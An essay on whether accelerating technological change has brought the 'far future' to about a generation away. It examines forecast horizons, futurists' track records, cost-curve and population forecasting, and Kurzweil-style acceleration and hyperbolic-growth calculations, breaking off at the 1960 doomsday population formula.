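# Whether Accelerating Technology Brings the Far Future Within a Generation

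## The near future, the far future and the claim that a generation now separates them

People who write about the future usually divide it in two. The near future is the period in which the world stays recognisable enough to usefully forecast its main features, such as how people earn a living, how they govern themselves and what their machines can do. The far future is everything after that, however many years away it begins. Older futurists often put the boundary centuries away. Since the 1980s a number of writers, many of them focused on computers, have argued that technology changes the world faster each decade, so the boundary is now about a generation away.

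Forecasters can judge how far ahead a forecast is useful by its prediction horizon, the distance ahead at which forecasts of that kind stop beating a simple baseline, such as the guess that next year will look like this one. Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, trace the idea back at least to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In their slightly more general version, the forecaster chooses a measure of forecast quality and a minimum useful level, and the horizon is the distance ahead at which the average forecast falls below that level. A horizon therefore depends on the quantity being forecast and the standard chosen. Petchey and colleagues cite a laboratory community of aquatic organisms, whose numbers researchers could predict only 15 to 30 days ahead, and influenza outbreaks, whose peak researchers predicted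 up to seven weeks ahead. Horizons can also lengthen, as they have in weather forecasting over recent decades because of faster computers and better ways of feeding observations into models.

No single horizon of this kind marks the end of the near future. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, and nobody can reliably predict next month's share prices, but neither fact helps much in judging when the world stops being recognisable. That happens only when forecasts of most of the main features of life fail, and people can reasonably disagree about which features those are.

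A generation here means about 25 to 30 years, the usual age difference between parents and their children. *Ancient DNA reveals a family ossuary and long-distance migration* cites a cross-cultural survey by Fenner that puts a mother's average age at a birth at 27.3 years in industrialised nations and only slightly lower, at 25.6, among hunter-gatherers. *Estimating the human mutation rate from autozygous segments reveals population differences* cites a direct estimate of 26 to 30 years for the long-term generation interval.

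### A boundary in years and a boundary in change

Some writers define the far future by a number of years. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important thing about our actions is their effect on the far future. They take the far future to be everything after some time t, where t is surprisingly distant, "say, 100 years". Another version of the paper gives "100 or even 1000 years". The tenfold difference hardly affects their argument, because they are weighing the time before t against a future that might last a billion years on Earth alone. They chose the number for convenience, and it doesn't depend on anything about the world in 2121.

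If the far future is defined as starting 100 years from now, it started in 2000 for someone living in 1900 and starts in 2126 for someone living in 2026, and no invention can bring it closer. Someone who says that the far future used to be centuries away and is now a generation away must be defining it by a certain amount of change instead. Under that definition, if the world changes twice as fast, the far future arrives in half the time.

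The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa describes in some detail a boundary of this second sort, though for the present rather than the near future. In *Terrorists and High-Speed Surfers*, Rosa (2011) borrows the idea of a "contraction of the present" from the philosopher Hermann Lübbe. On this view, the past is what no longer holds, the future is what does not hold yet, and the present is the span in between, when people can rely on past experience to know what to expect. That span shrinks when customs and institutions go out of date sooner.

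Rosa looks to families and jobs for evidence of the shrinkage. In agrarian societies, a household kept its structure for centuries and a son inherited his father's occupation. In what Rosa calls classical modernity, a family lasted about as long as the couple at its centre, and a son chose his own trade, but generally only once. Now many marriages end before either partner dies, and Rosa cites Richard Sennett's observation that an American worker with an academic education changes jobs eleven times in forty years. Change was once slower than the turnover of generations, then matched it, and is now faster.

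These are deliberately simplified types, and Rosa admits in *What Is Social Acceleration?* that sociologists have no agreed way to measure the rate of social change. The historian Peter Laslett distinguished nineteen kinds of it. Rosa also allows that the present may shrink in one part of society while it stands still or expands in another. So if the far future begins after a certain amount of change, its start can move further away as well as closer, and different parts of life may reach it at different dates. Rosa's measure also does not show where the near future ends, because a person can go through eleven jobs and two marriages in a world whose main features were quite easy to foresee.

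### Where science fiction writers put the future

Novelists who write about the future have to choose at least a rough date, and their choices give some indication of how far ahead each period thought the familiar world would last. Early writers chose distant dates. L. S. Mercier's utopia of 1771, whose English title was *Memoirs of the Year Two Thousand Five Hundred*, takes place some seven centuries ahead. Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) shows an ideal society in the year 2000. Hugo Gernsback, about as keen on new gadgets as any writer of the time, subtitled a serial that began in 1911 "A Romance of the Year 2660". The SF Encyclopedia's "Near Future" entry explains these distances by arguing that fiction about the near future could not emerge until people generally realised that important changes might happen within a single lifetime. Such fiction did not emerge until the late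 nineteenth century, apart from political warnings such as an 1831 pamphlet on the dangers of the Reform Bill. Before then, writers used remote dates mainly to set a story somewhere else.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described the opposite difficulty in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in concrete detail what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their most fantastic inventions millions of years ahead, but their careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future. Vinge wrote that galactic empires might once have seemed possible only for post-human beings, and that now even interplanetary ones did.

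Vinge used the term Singularity for the point at which our old models of the world fail because intelligences greater than human have begun to drive progress. He expected it by 2030. Though optimistic about technology, he admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable regarding such events from "one thousand years remove ... instead of twenty". Years later, in *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with Mike Godwin for *Reason*, he said that if the Singularity were a thousand years off, many people, "the likes of Ben Franklin" among them, would see it as the happy outcome of centuries of human effort. The chance that it would come within twenty years made it frightening, he said. Godwin's introduction contrasts Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* and Frank Herbert's *Dune*, which put more or less familiar people thousands of years in the future, with the many leading writers of the 2000s who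 would not speculate more than twenty years ahead.

A rough count of published fiction gives this account only partial support. For io9's *A Chart that Reveals How Science Fiction Futures Changed Over Time*, Annalee Newitz and two researchers dated the settings of over 250 books, films, television programmes and comics from 1880 to 2010. They counted anything up to 50 years ahead as near future, 51 to 500 years as middle future and the rest as far future. Near-future settings became more common after the 1940s and peaked in the 1980s. But the middle future was the most popular setting across the whole period, and far-future stories suddenly multiplied in the 2000s, when Vinge's wall should have been closest.

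With around twenty works per decade, a handful of titles could produce such a jump. The jump may also fit Vinge's report better than it first appears to, since many of the new far-future stories were about life after a singularity. Writers have found ways to tell such stories without predicting anything, so a far-future setting is poor evidence that a novel's author could foresee that future. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Singularity* describes several of these methods. Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) carries its characters past the singularity in suspended animation, and Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) puts it well before the story opens.

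Newitz's cut-offs also mix up the two kinds of boundary. They are numbers of years, which Newitz calls slightly arbitrary, but Newitz defends them by how much changes. Up to 500 years out, as in *Star Trek*, "the world is still recognizably our own", while beyond that humanity is radically altered and the Earth is unrecognisable or gone. If that much change arrived in 30 years, the cut-offs would put the label "far future" on the wrong stories.

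### The same shift outside fiction

In *The Singularity*, an essay for the Long Now Foundation, Stewart Brand (1999) similarly observed that people in ordinary talk had begun to count the near future in months and the distant future "in terms of years instead of decades or centuries". They treated whatever lay decades away, past the imagined "event horizon" (the edge of a black hole, beyond which nothing can be seen), as unknowable. Brand was describing attitudes, gave no figures, and wrote at the height of the internet boom. He thought the prospect of a singularity was changing how people behaved, whether or not one ever came, and was making haste look like a virtue. He assumed that humanity would "dodge it or finesse it".

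Twenty years later, the terms "near future" and "far future" were causing practical problems for people who work to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. They had often justified their work by the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. In *The ‘far future’ is not just the far future*, Kristoffersson (2020) objected that most of them also expected a great technological transformation within 50 years. He cited a 2017 survey by Walsh in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. The median age in the world was 29.6 years and life expectancy at birth was 72.2, so the average person then alive could expect to live about another 40 years. A transformation on that schedule would affect them, their children and their grandchildren.

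Kristoffersson therefore thought that calling all this work "far future" was misleading and encouraged people to dwell on how hard it is to influence anything so remote. He proposed keeping the term for work whose effects would fall almost entirely more than 50 years ahead, and saying "future" for the rest. One reader preferred "long-term future", saying that "far future" suggests benefits that nobody will see until much later. Kristoffersson thought "long term" already had too many meanings and suggested "full future" instead.

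Kristoffersson used "far future" in the calendar sense, so he concluded that the transformation belongs to the near future. If the far future is instead defined by how much has changed, the same expectation means that it begins within 50 years. Both descriptions have the same events happening at the same time, but "far future" measures time in one and change in the other. Much of the apparent disagreement about how close the far future has come is due to this difference in meaning.

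### The argument in five steps

The case for a boundary about a generation away can be put as follows.

1. The boundary between the near and the far future lies at a certain amount of change, whatever the date.
2. The amount of change per year is rising.
3. Feedback will keep it rising, first from electronics and then from smarter-than-human AI.
4. Change this fast defeats attempts to forecast the main features of the world.
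5. So the boundary is now about a generation away.

Step 1 is a choice of definition. Anyone who prefers to define the far future by the calendar can reject it, but the conclusion then means nothing. Step 2 claims that change is accelerating, which is a stronger claim than that change continues. If the world changed by the same amount every year, the boundary between the near and far future would always be the same number of years away, as it is under a calendar definition.

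Step 3 gives a cause for the rise, which might stop without one. Feedback is a loop in which a technology speeds up the work of improving it, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. Smarter-than-human AI means AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research, so the loop could run with little human help. Believers in acceleration differ in how much their arguments depend on AI. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary technical progress. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical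 riches that it never properly absorbed.

Step 4 is easy to overlook, but the argument needs some reason why a world that changes faster should also be less predictable. The near future ends when useful forecasts are no longer possible, and fast change can still be predictable if it follows a steady curve. Vinge based his own forecast on such a curve, the long and regular improvement of computer hardware.

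Even if all four premises are true, the number in step 5 does not follow. They imply that the boundary is getting closer, but not whether it started a thousand years away or fifty. Arriving at "about a generation" requires estimates of how much change makes a world unrecognisable and how fast the world is now changing, and Rosa's trouble with measurement applies to both.

That gap allows two rival answers. The first is that the far future is still centuries away. Its defenders can deny that change is speeding up, expect the feedback to fade, or accept both premises but argue that it takes far more than new machines to make human life unrecognisable. The second is that the boundary is now only years away, as the people Brand overheard already seemed to assume in 1999. Its defenders can accept every premise and think that the loop in step 3 is further along.

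## How far ahead people have been able to forecast

The claim that the near future has shrunk to about a generation assumes that it used to be longer. Checking this requires knowing how far ahead people could usefully forecast before advanced AI existed. The obvious evidence is the many old forecasts whose dates have passed, but most of them are no use as a test.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more are. His employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, needed such forecasts for its own decisions. He found that most writing on the subject was anecdotal, with believers in long-range forecasting listing a few predictions that looked prescient and skeptics listing a few famous failures. He looked for large, systematically scored collections of forecasts, found a handful, paid for one more study, and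 concluded that he could learn little from any of them.

### What a fair test needs

A forecast has to be precise enough to check. One from 1980 put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, and anyone can compare that with the later count. A 1964 forecast gave 1972 to 1988 as the period for "reliable weather forecasts" without specifying how accurate a reliable forecast is. Another from 1964 gave 1971 to 1991 for a central data store with "wide access". Muehlhauser points out that this came true in quite different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even precise claims can be hard to check. A 1980 forecast had 400 cities passing a million inhabitants by 2000, but the researchers who tried to score it found two sources with figures for other years but none for 2000, so they had to guess.

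Forecasters also need to say how sure they are. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence, but not for someone who claimed 90%. Old long-range forecasts rarely include probabilities, and words like "likely" mean very different things to different people.

When forecasters do give probabilities, researchers often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who gives every event 50% always scores 0.25.

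Finally, locating a prediction horizon requires a baseline, because anyone can be right by sticking to easy questions. The baseline could be a poll of educated people taken when the forecast was made, or a straight line through the past data.

Muehlhauser also thought forecasters had little reason to try hard, since even the people who ran the best-known exercises seem never to have checked their results. Few studies could show which methods improved forecasts, and he could not tell how far a good record on one sort of question carries over to another. This last problem is serious for forecasts of the near future, because its "main features" include many sorts of question.

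### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which included a list of 100 technical innovations they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". The list looked 33 years ahead, slightly more than a generation, and is one of the few old sets of technology forecasts that someone has scored as a whole.

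Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, assessed technology forecasts from *The Year 2000*. As Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast separately on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 not yet, a 4 just wrong, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, so an invention that was merely late counted as a miss. About 45% passed.

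The judges gave their best ratings to cheap high-capacity communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst ratings to human hibernation, which the list included twice (for days and for months), to nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and to inexpensive missile defence.

Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than 45%. They wrote that for every item one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the inventions to arrive, or that they thought 90 to 95 of them had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90% each. Muehlhauser prefers the bolder reading because of a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets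 "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the second list was less likely than the first, everything on the first must have been above 83%.

Assigning 83% to every item, when 45% of them came true, gives a Brier score of about 0.39. Kahn and Wiener would have had a much better score, 0.25, if they had assigned 50% to all hundred items.

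They have some excuses. They said the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future, though Muehlhauser thinks this disclaimer applied to its broad scenarios and not to the list. Some items were so vague ("new techniques for keeping physically fit") that the judges disagreed about whether they had happened. Since nobody polled other experts in 1967, we can't tell how hard the questions looked at the time.

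Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those in computers and communications were right, while no other field did better than about 50%. He thinks this is because people in 1967 could already see computing getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and only had to assume that this would continue.

The economist John Kay noticed that the same book mostly overestimated change. Anyone in 1966 who projected the recent pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and everyday life would have expected far more than happened. Only in electronics would they have expected too little. The world of 2000 was therefore in many ways more like 1967 than Kahn and Wiener thought it would be. People wore much the same fabrics and did not live under the sea. These errors are weak evidence that 2000 lay beyond the near future of 1967, because a forecast of little change would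 have been fairly accurate for much of it.

Reviews of other futurists have reached opposite conclusions. In a 2022 review, Dan Luu himself graded predictions by futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones. He rated the physicist Michio Kaku 3% accurate and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Ray Kurzweil, who expects technology to improve at an ever-increasing rate, got 7%, although his admirers claim 86%. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year within a decade. According to Luu, the true figure at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the gains were, if anything, slowing.

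Luu also found some good forecasters, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who was right 50% of the time, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who was right 100% of the time. Luu chose them from memory because they had done well, and Caplan earned his score mainly by betting against other people's bold claims. Luu thinks the poor forecasters applied one big idea to everything, while the good ones knew their subjects in detail and learned from their mistakes.

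Karnofsky (2022) was more forgiving in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He commissioned Arb Research to score predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made in their non-fiction, counting only those that looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Asimov impressed Karnofsky because many of his correct predictions had not been obvious. Heinlein did not, since some of his correct predictions were obvious ones, such as that there would be no time travel.

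Neither Luu nor Karnofsky had a baseline, and Karnofsky says so. The grading is also disputable. A reader of Karnofsky's post noticed that the scorers had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. The gap between 7% and 50% is weak evidence about skill, because the reviews differed in people, questions and strictness. Like Albright, both reviewers found that bold claims about particular inventions decades ahead fail at least as often as they succeed.

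### Bombs and borders after 25 years

A much better designed test comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting experts' forecasts in the 1980s. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully score until 2022. The claims were precise, every forecaster gave a probability, and there were two baselines for comparison.

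In both years, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether a secession or a dispute with a neighbour would change a country's borders. Over 25 years, the change asked about happened in 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as specialists if the topic was a large part of their professional work.

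One baseline was a forecast of no change. The other gave every country the same probability of change, equal to the share of countries that did change over the period. No forecaster could have known that share in advance, so the second baseline is hard to beat. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were as follows.

| Question and distance | No change | True base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
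|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, both groups still beat both baselines on nuclear weapons and borders, so the prediction horizon for these questions was longer than 25 years. On borders, though, the forecasters' advantage over the base rate shrank, from about a third less error at 5 and 10 years to only about a tenth less at 25. Error on borders grew two and a half times as fast as error on nuclear weapons.

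Expertise helped people forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. Looking 25 years ahead, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare and test a weapon and 9% to those that didn't. Generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists gave 37% to the changes that happened and 14% to those that didn't, slightly worse than the generalists' 41% and 14%. Perhaps this is because building a bomb takes a long programme that specialists can watch, while a border can move after a single war or government collapse.

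The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 spent about a minute on each country. The nuclear result depends entirely on India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately picked topics that change slowly, to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

They also checked how much of the specialists' success was due to luck. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the generalists put it at 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse than the generalists if one had happened before 2007. A single event of that size could also have made the world unrecognisable, and a good record of forecasting borders would not have helped anyone predict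 it.

Still, the study provides some evidence that people can forecast a few slow-moving political or economic questions ten years out. Tetlock had earlier written, in a remark that Muehlhauser quotes, that there was no evidence of anyone predicting politics or economics that far ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

### The falling cost of technologies

Albright attributed the good computing forecasts to the steady trend people had to follow. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used the costs of many technologies to test how far such trends can be trusted.

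Their model treats the natural logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Using the logarithm means that a fall from $100 to $50 counts the same as a fall from $2 to $1. Each year the log cost changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% in a typical year. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the cost in all later years.

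To forecast τ years ahead, a forecaster takes the average yearly change in log cost over the past m years, multiplies it by τ, and adds the result to today's log cost. Two things then go wrong. New shocks accumulate over the τ years, which adds K²τ to the expected squared error. The forecaster's estimate of the drift is also slightly off, because it comes from only m noisy years. Its expected squared error is K²/m for a single year, and since the same mistake repeats every year, it grows with the square of the distance, to K²τ²/m. The total is

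K² × (τ + τ²/m).

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.15. Suppose the forecaster has 20 years of data. Ten years ahead, the bracket is 10 + 100/20 = 15, the squared error is 0.0225 × 15 ≈ 0.34, and its square root is 0.58. The typical forecast therefore misses by a factor of e^0.58, or about 1.8. If the forecast is $1, an actual price of $1.80 or 56 cents would be ordinary. Thirty years ahead, the bracket is 30 + 900/20 = 75 and the factor is about 3.7. The full formula also multiplies the squared error by (m−1)/(m−3), because forecasters must estimate K too, but this raises the factors only to about 1.85 and 3.9.

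To test the model, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, polyester fibre, milk and beer. For each past year, they forecast later costs from the previous five yearly changes and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because a shock in one year tends to bring another in the same direction the next. A version of the model that allows for this fits well. In the solar example, it raises the typical error to a factor of about 2.2 at 10 years and 5.8 at 30, though 30 years is further ahead than they tested.

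A factor of 5.8 is much smaller than the typical error from expecting no change. At a drift of −0.10, the cost falls to a twentieth of its starting level in 30 years, so a forecast of no change would typically be out by a factor of about 20. New shocks affect both forecasts equally, so in the simple model following the trend is more accurate on average at every distance, as long as the size of the drift is greater than K/√m. For solar panels, the drift is 0.10 in size and K/√m is 0.034. The prediction horizon for such a cost therefore lasts as long as the trend does.

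Forecasters don't know in advance which trends will last. Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies using the complete records, and the 13 they dropped included nuclear electricity, whose cost in the United States doubled or tripled. For decades, American experts' forecasts of that cost were too low by a factor of roughly three. Among the technologies that improved, the faster ones had larger shocks, and beyond about 11 years progress tended to be a little slower than the trend.

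Using more information has not made forecasts much better so far. Some forecasters use Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to its total past production instead of to the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this method with forecasting from the date and finds that the two usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Progress can also be very uneven even when the average is steady. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tracked the best performance on sale each year among about 1.74 million electronic components in distributors' catalogues. In the 29 capabilities they studied closely, 78% of the spells of large improvement lasted a single year. When they tried to forecast the next advance in 204 capabilities, adding data on product mix and competition between manufacturers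 made the forecasts no better than those based on past performance alone. So even in electronics, a forecaster may know roughly where a trend is going without knowing when the next jump will come.

A cost curve also doesn't show what people will do with a cheap technology. Kay notes that the automated grocery shops on Kahn and Wiener's list had become technically feasible by the time he wrote, but people didn't want them.

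### What people could foresee for decades

World population probably has the best forecasting record of the main features of life. According to the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), United Nations demographers in 1958 expected 6.28 billion people in 2000. The estimate for that year was 6.06 billion, so their forecast, made more than 40 years ahead, was 3.6% too high. The UN's worst projection for 2000, made in 1968, was off by 7%. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023), using newer estimates of past populations, finds that most UN world projections since 1968 missed by 1% or 2% and none by more than 5%. By comparison, assuming no change from the 1975 population of 4.1 billion would have given a figure about a third too low for 2000.

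Demographers have an unusual advantage in forecasting, because most people alive today will still be alive in three or four decades. Errors for different countries also partly cancel out in the world total. For single countries, the National Research Council puts the average error in population forecasts at under 5% after 5 years and 17% after 30 years. In the Middle East and North Africa, where migration was hard to foresee, the average error was almost 25% after 25 years.

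People have been able to make useful forecasts 20 or more years ahead about population, the cost of steadily improving technologies and which countries have nuclear weapons, all of which change slowly or at a steady rate. On other questions, forecasters failed well within ten years. In Tetlock's earlier research, which mostly looked one to five years ahead, experts had trouble beating simple base rates when predicting who would lead a country, which policies would change and how the economy would do. Muehlhauser thinks nobody can predict better than chance which party will hold a majority two elections from now. Forecasts of particular inventions were good where there was a trend to follow and poor elsewhere.

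How hard something is to forecast depends on more than how far ahead it is. Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that it may be very hard to predict where a traveller will be one hour after setting out, but easy to predict that she will have reached her destination after five hours.

Even so, these records don't support the idea that the near future was centuries long in the twentieth century, because their forecasts covered decades rather than centuries. People could predict population size and which machines would keep getting cheaper three or four decades ahead, but not who would govern or what most of the new inventions would be.

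One has to look further back to find a near future that lasted centuries. Bostrom notes that through most of history technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice, and cites the economist Robert Heilbroner's view that until about 1700 people expected material life to stay as it was. A farmer in 1300 who assumed that his great-grandchildren would farm much as he did was probably right. He was only guessing that nothing would change, but the forecast was still useful. By the 1960s, that guess no longer worked for population or electronics. The boundary between the near and far future had probably moved from centuries to decades away before AI had much to do with it, so a boundary one generation away would not be very different from the one Kahn and Wiener already faced in 1967.

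## How faster change shortens the time to an unfamiliar world

If the far future begins after enough change to make the world unrecognisable, and the amount of change per year is rising, the time until it begins depends only on how much change that takes and how quickly the yearly amount rises.

A year's worth of change at today's rate makes a convenient unit for the first number. Suppose the far future begins after 100 of these units, or a century's worth of change. If the rate never rises, it is 100 years away. Now suppose the yearly amount doubles every D years. After t years the world changes 2^(t/D) times as fast as it does today, and adding up these rates over T years gives a total of

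(D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1),

where ln 2 is about 0.693. Turning this around gives the time it takes to accumulate an amount of change C:

T = D × log₂(1 + C × ln 2 / D).

With C = 100 and D = 10, the bracket is 1 + 6.93 = 7.93, which is 2 to the power of 2.99, so a century's worth of change takes about 30 years. The table gives the years for other assumptions.

| Amount of change (years at today's rate) | Rate stays constant | Rate doubles every 35 years | Every 20 years | Every 10 years |
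|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 24 | 21 | 16 |
| 100 | 100 | 55 | 43 | 30 |
| 300 | 300 | 98 | 70 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 153 | 103 | 61 |

People disagree about how much change makes a world unrecognisable, but the disagreement matters less if the rate of change doubles every decade. In the last column, tripling the required amount from 100 to 300 adds only 14 years.

The doubling time matters much more to the claim that the boundary is a generation away. To fit a century's worth of change into 25 to 30 years, the rate of change has to double every seven to ten years, and to fit in three centuries' worth, it has to double every four and a half to six. If the rate doubles every 35 years, change is still accelerating, but a century's worth takes about two generations.

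The doubling time depends on what counts as change. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts the world's economic output in 2019 at twice its level in 2000. If change means extra output, the amount added each year has recently been doubling about every 19 years, and a century's worth of change would take 42 years. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by roughly 2% a year, so it doubles about every 35 years. But one could argue that going from $1,000 a head to $2,000 changes a country about as much as going from $10,000 to $20,000. On that view, steady percentage growth is not acceleration, and a century's worth of change takes a century. Only direct measures of the pace of technological change could help to choose between these definitions.

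### Twenty thousand years of progress

In the best-known calculation of this kind, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that people in the 21st century would see about 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate" (*The Law of Accelerating Returns*, 2001). He expected this to end in a singularity, which he defined as technological change so fast and deep that it ruptures human history, though he added that growth rates would remain finite.

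Kurzweil assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at its final rate, the first is worth 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress at the starting rate, the second 40, and the tenth 10 × 1,024 = 10,240, for a total of 20,460 over the century. The same method gives exactly Kurzweil's other figure, a century of progress in 25 years, since 20 + 40 + (5 × 8) = 100. This method somewhat overstates progress, because the rate only reaches its final value at the end of each decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the century contains about 14,800 years of progress and the first 25 years contain about 67.

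The choice of doubling time matters far more than that correction. The century contains about 890 years of progress at today's rate if the rate doubles every 20 years, but about 315 if it doubles every 35 years.

Kurzweil's unit of progress is the paradigm shift, a change in the basic method of solving a problem. He thought that by the year 1000 such a shift took a century or two, and that by 2001 it took only a few years. One of his examples was the World Wide Web, which had not existed a decade earlier. Measuring progress this way assumes that people can agree on what counts as a paradigm shift, and that one shift is about as big as another. If the shifts have become smaller as they have become more frequent, the world may not be changing any faster.

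If the rate of change has always doubled every ten years, all the change in history adds up to 10 / ln 2, or about 14 years' worth at today's rate, and the next ten years will bring as much again. *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, objected that people would then have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 BC and 1992, which it considered absurd by any reasonable definition of progress.

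Kurzweil has a partial answer, because he thought the doubling time used to be longer. He credited the 20th century with about 25 years of progress at the 2001 rate, more than a constant doubling time would allow. Even so, his assumptions imply that the world changed as much between 2001 and about 2015 as it did in the whole 20th century. That may be defensible for computing, but it is hard to believe of how people travelled, ate or governed themselves.

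Kurzweil's figure also changes meaning as people repeat it. According to Long Now's *Escape velocity*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2005, the next 100 years will bring changes equivalent to "the last 20,000 years". This is a far weaker claim than 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. By Kurzweil's figures, the 20th century made 25 years of progress at today's rate, and the last 20,000 years contain not much more than that. Because progress is accelerating, the next 15 or so years should match it.

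### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

If the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, growth is no longer exponential. In exponential growth, a quantity N grows by the same percentage each year, which mathematicians write as dN/dt = rN. It can become enormous, but it never becomes infinite at any particular date. In the simplest hyperbolic growth,

dN/dt = aN².

Here the percentage growth rate is aN, so it rises as N rises. Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, s, when N becomes infinite. Before then, N = 1 / (a(s − t)), and each doubling takes half the time that is left. With 64 years left, the next doubling takes 32 years, then 16, then 8, then 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 64 years.

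The historian Andrey Korotayev thinks Kurzweil was wrong to call his curve exponential. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) took a list of milestones that Kurzweil used, running from the origin of the galaxy to the decoding of DNA. He found that the number of milestones per year is almost exactly 2.054 / (2029 − t), where t is the year, so the rate would become infinite in 2029. A second list, compiled independently by the physicist Alexander Panov, gave 2027. Korotayev thinks change is more likely to stop accelerating around then and gradually slow down than to become infinitely fast.

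Lists of milestones are weak evidence for either forecast, even when a curve fits them well. People tend to list recent events in more detail than older ones. If a list has about as many events in the last 100 years as in the 900 years before that, and as many again in the 9,000 before those, the gaps between events shrink roughly in proportion to their distance from the present. A hyperbola will then fit well, and its end date will be close to when the list was made.

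### The population formula and 13 November 2026

Population figures leave less to the compiler's taste. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois' department of electrical engineering, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They noted that animals in a confined space, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, usually multiply more slowly as they become crowded. Humans can talk to each other and cooperate, so more people might instead find better ways of overcoming nature, and population might grow faster the larger it is. The researchers let the data determine how strongly growth depended on population. The result was very close to dN/dt = aN²:

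N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

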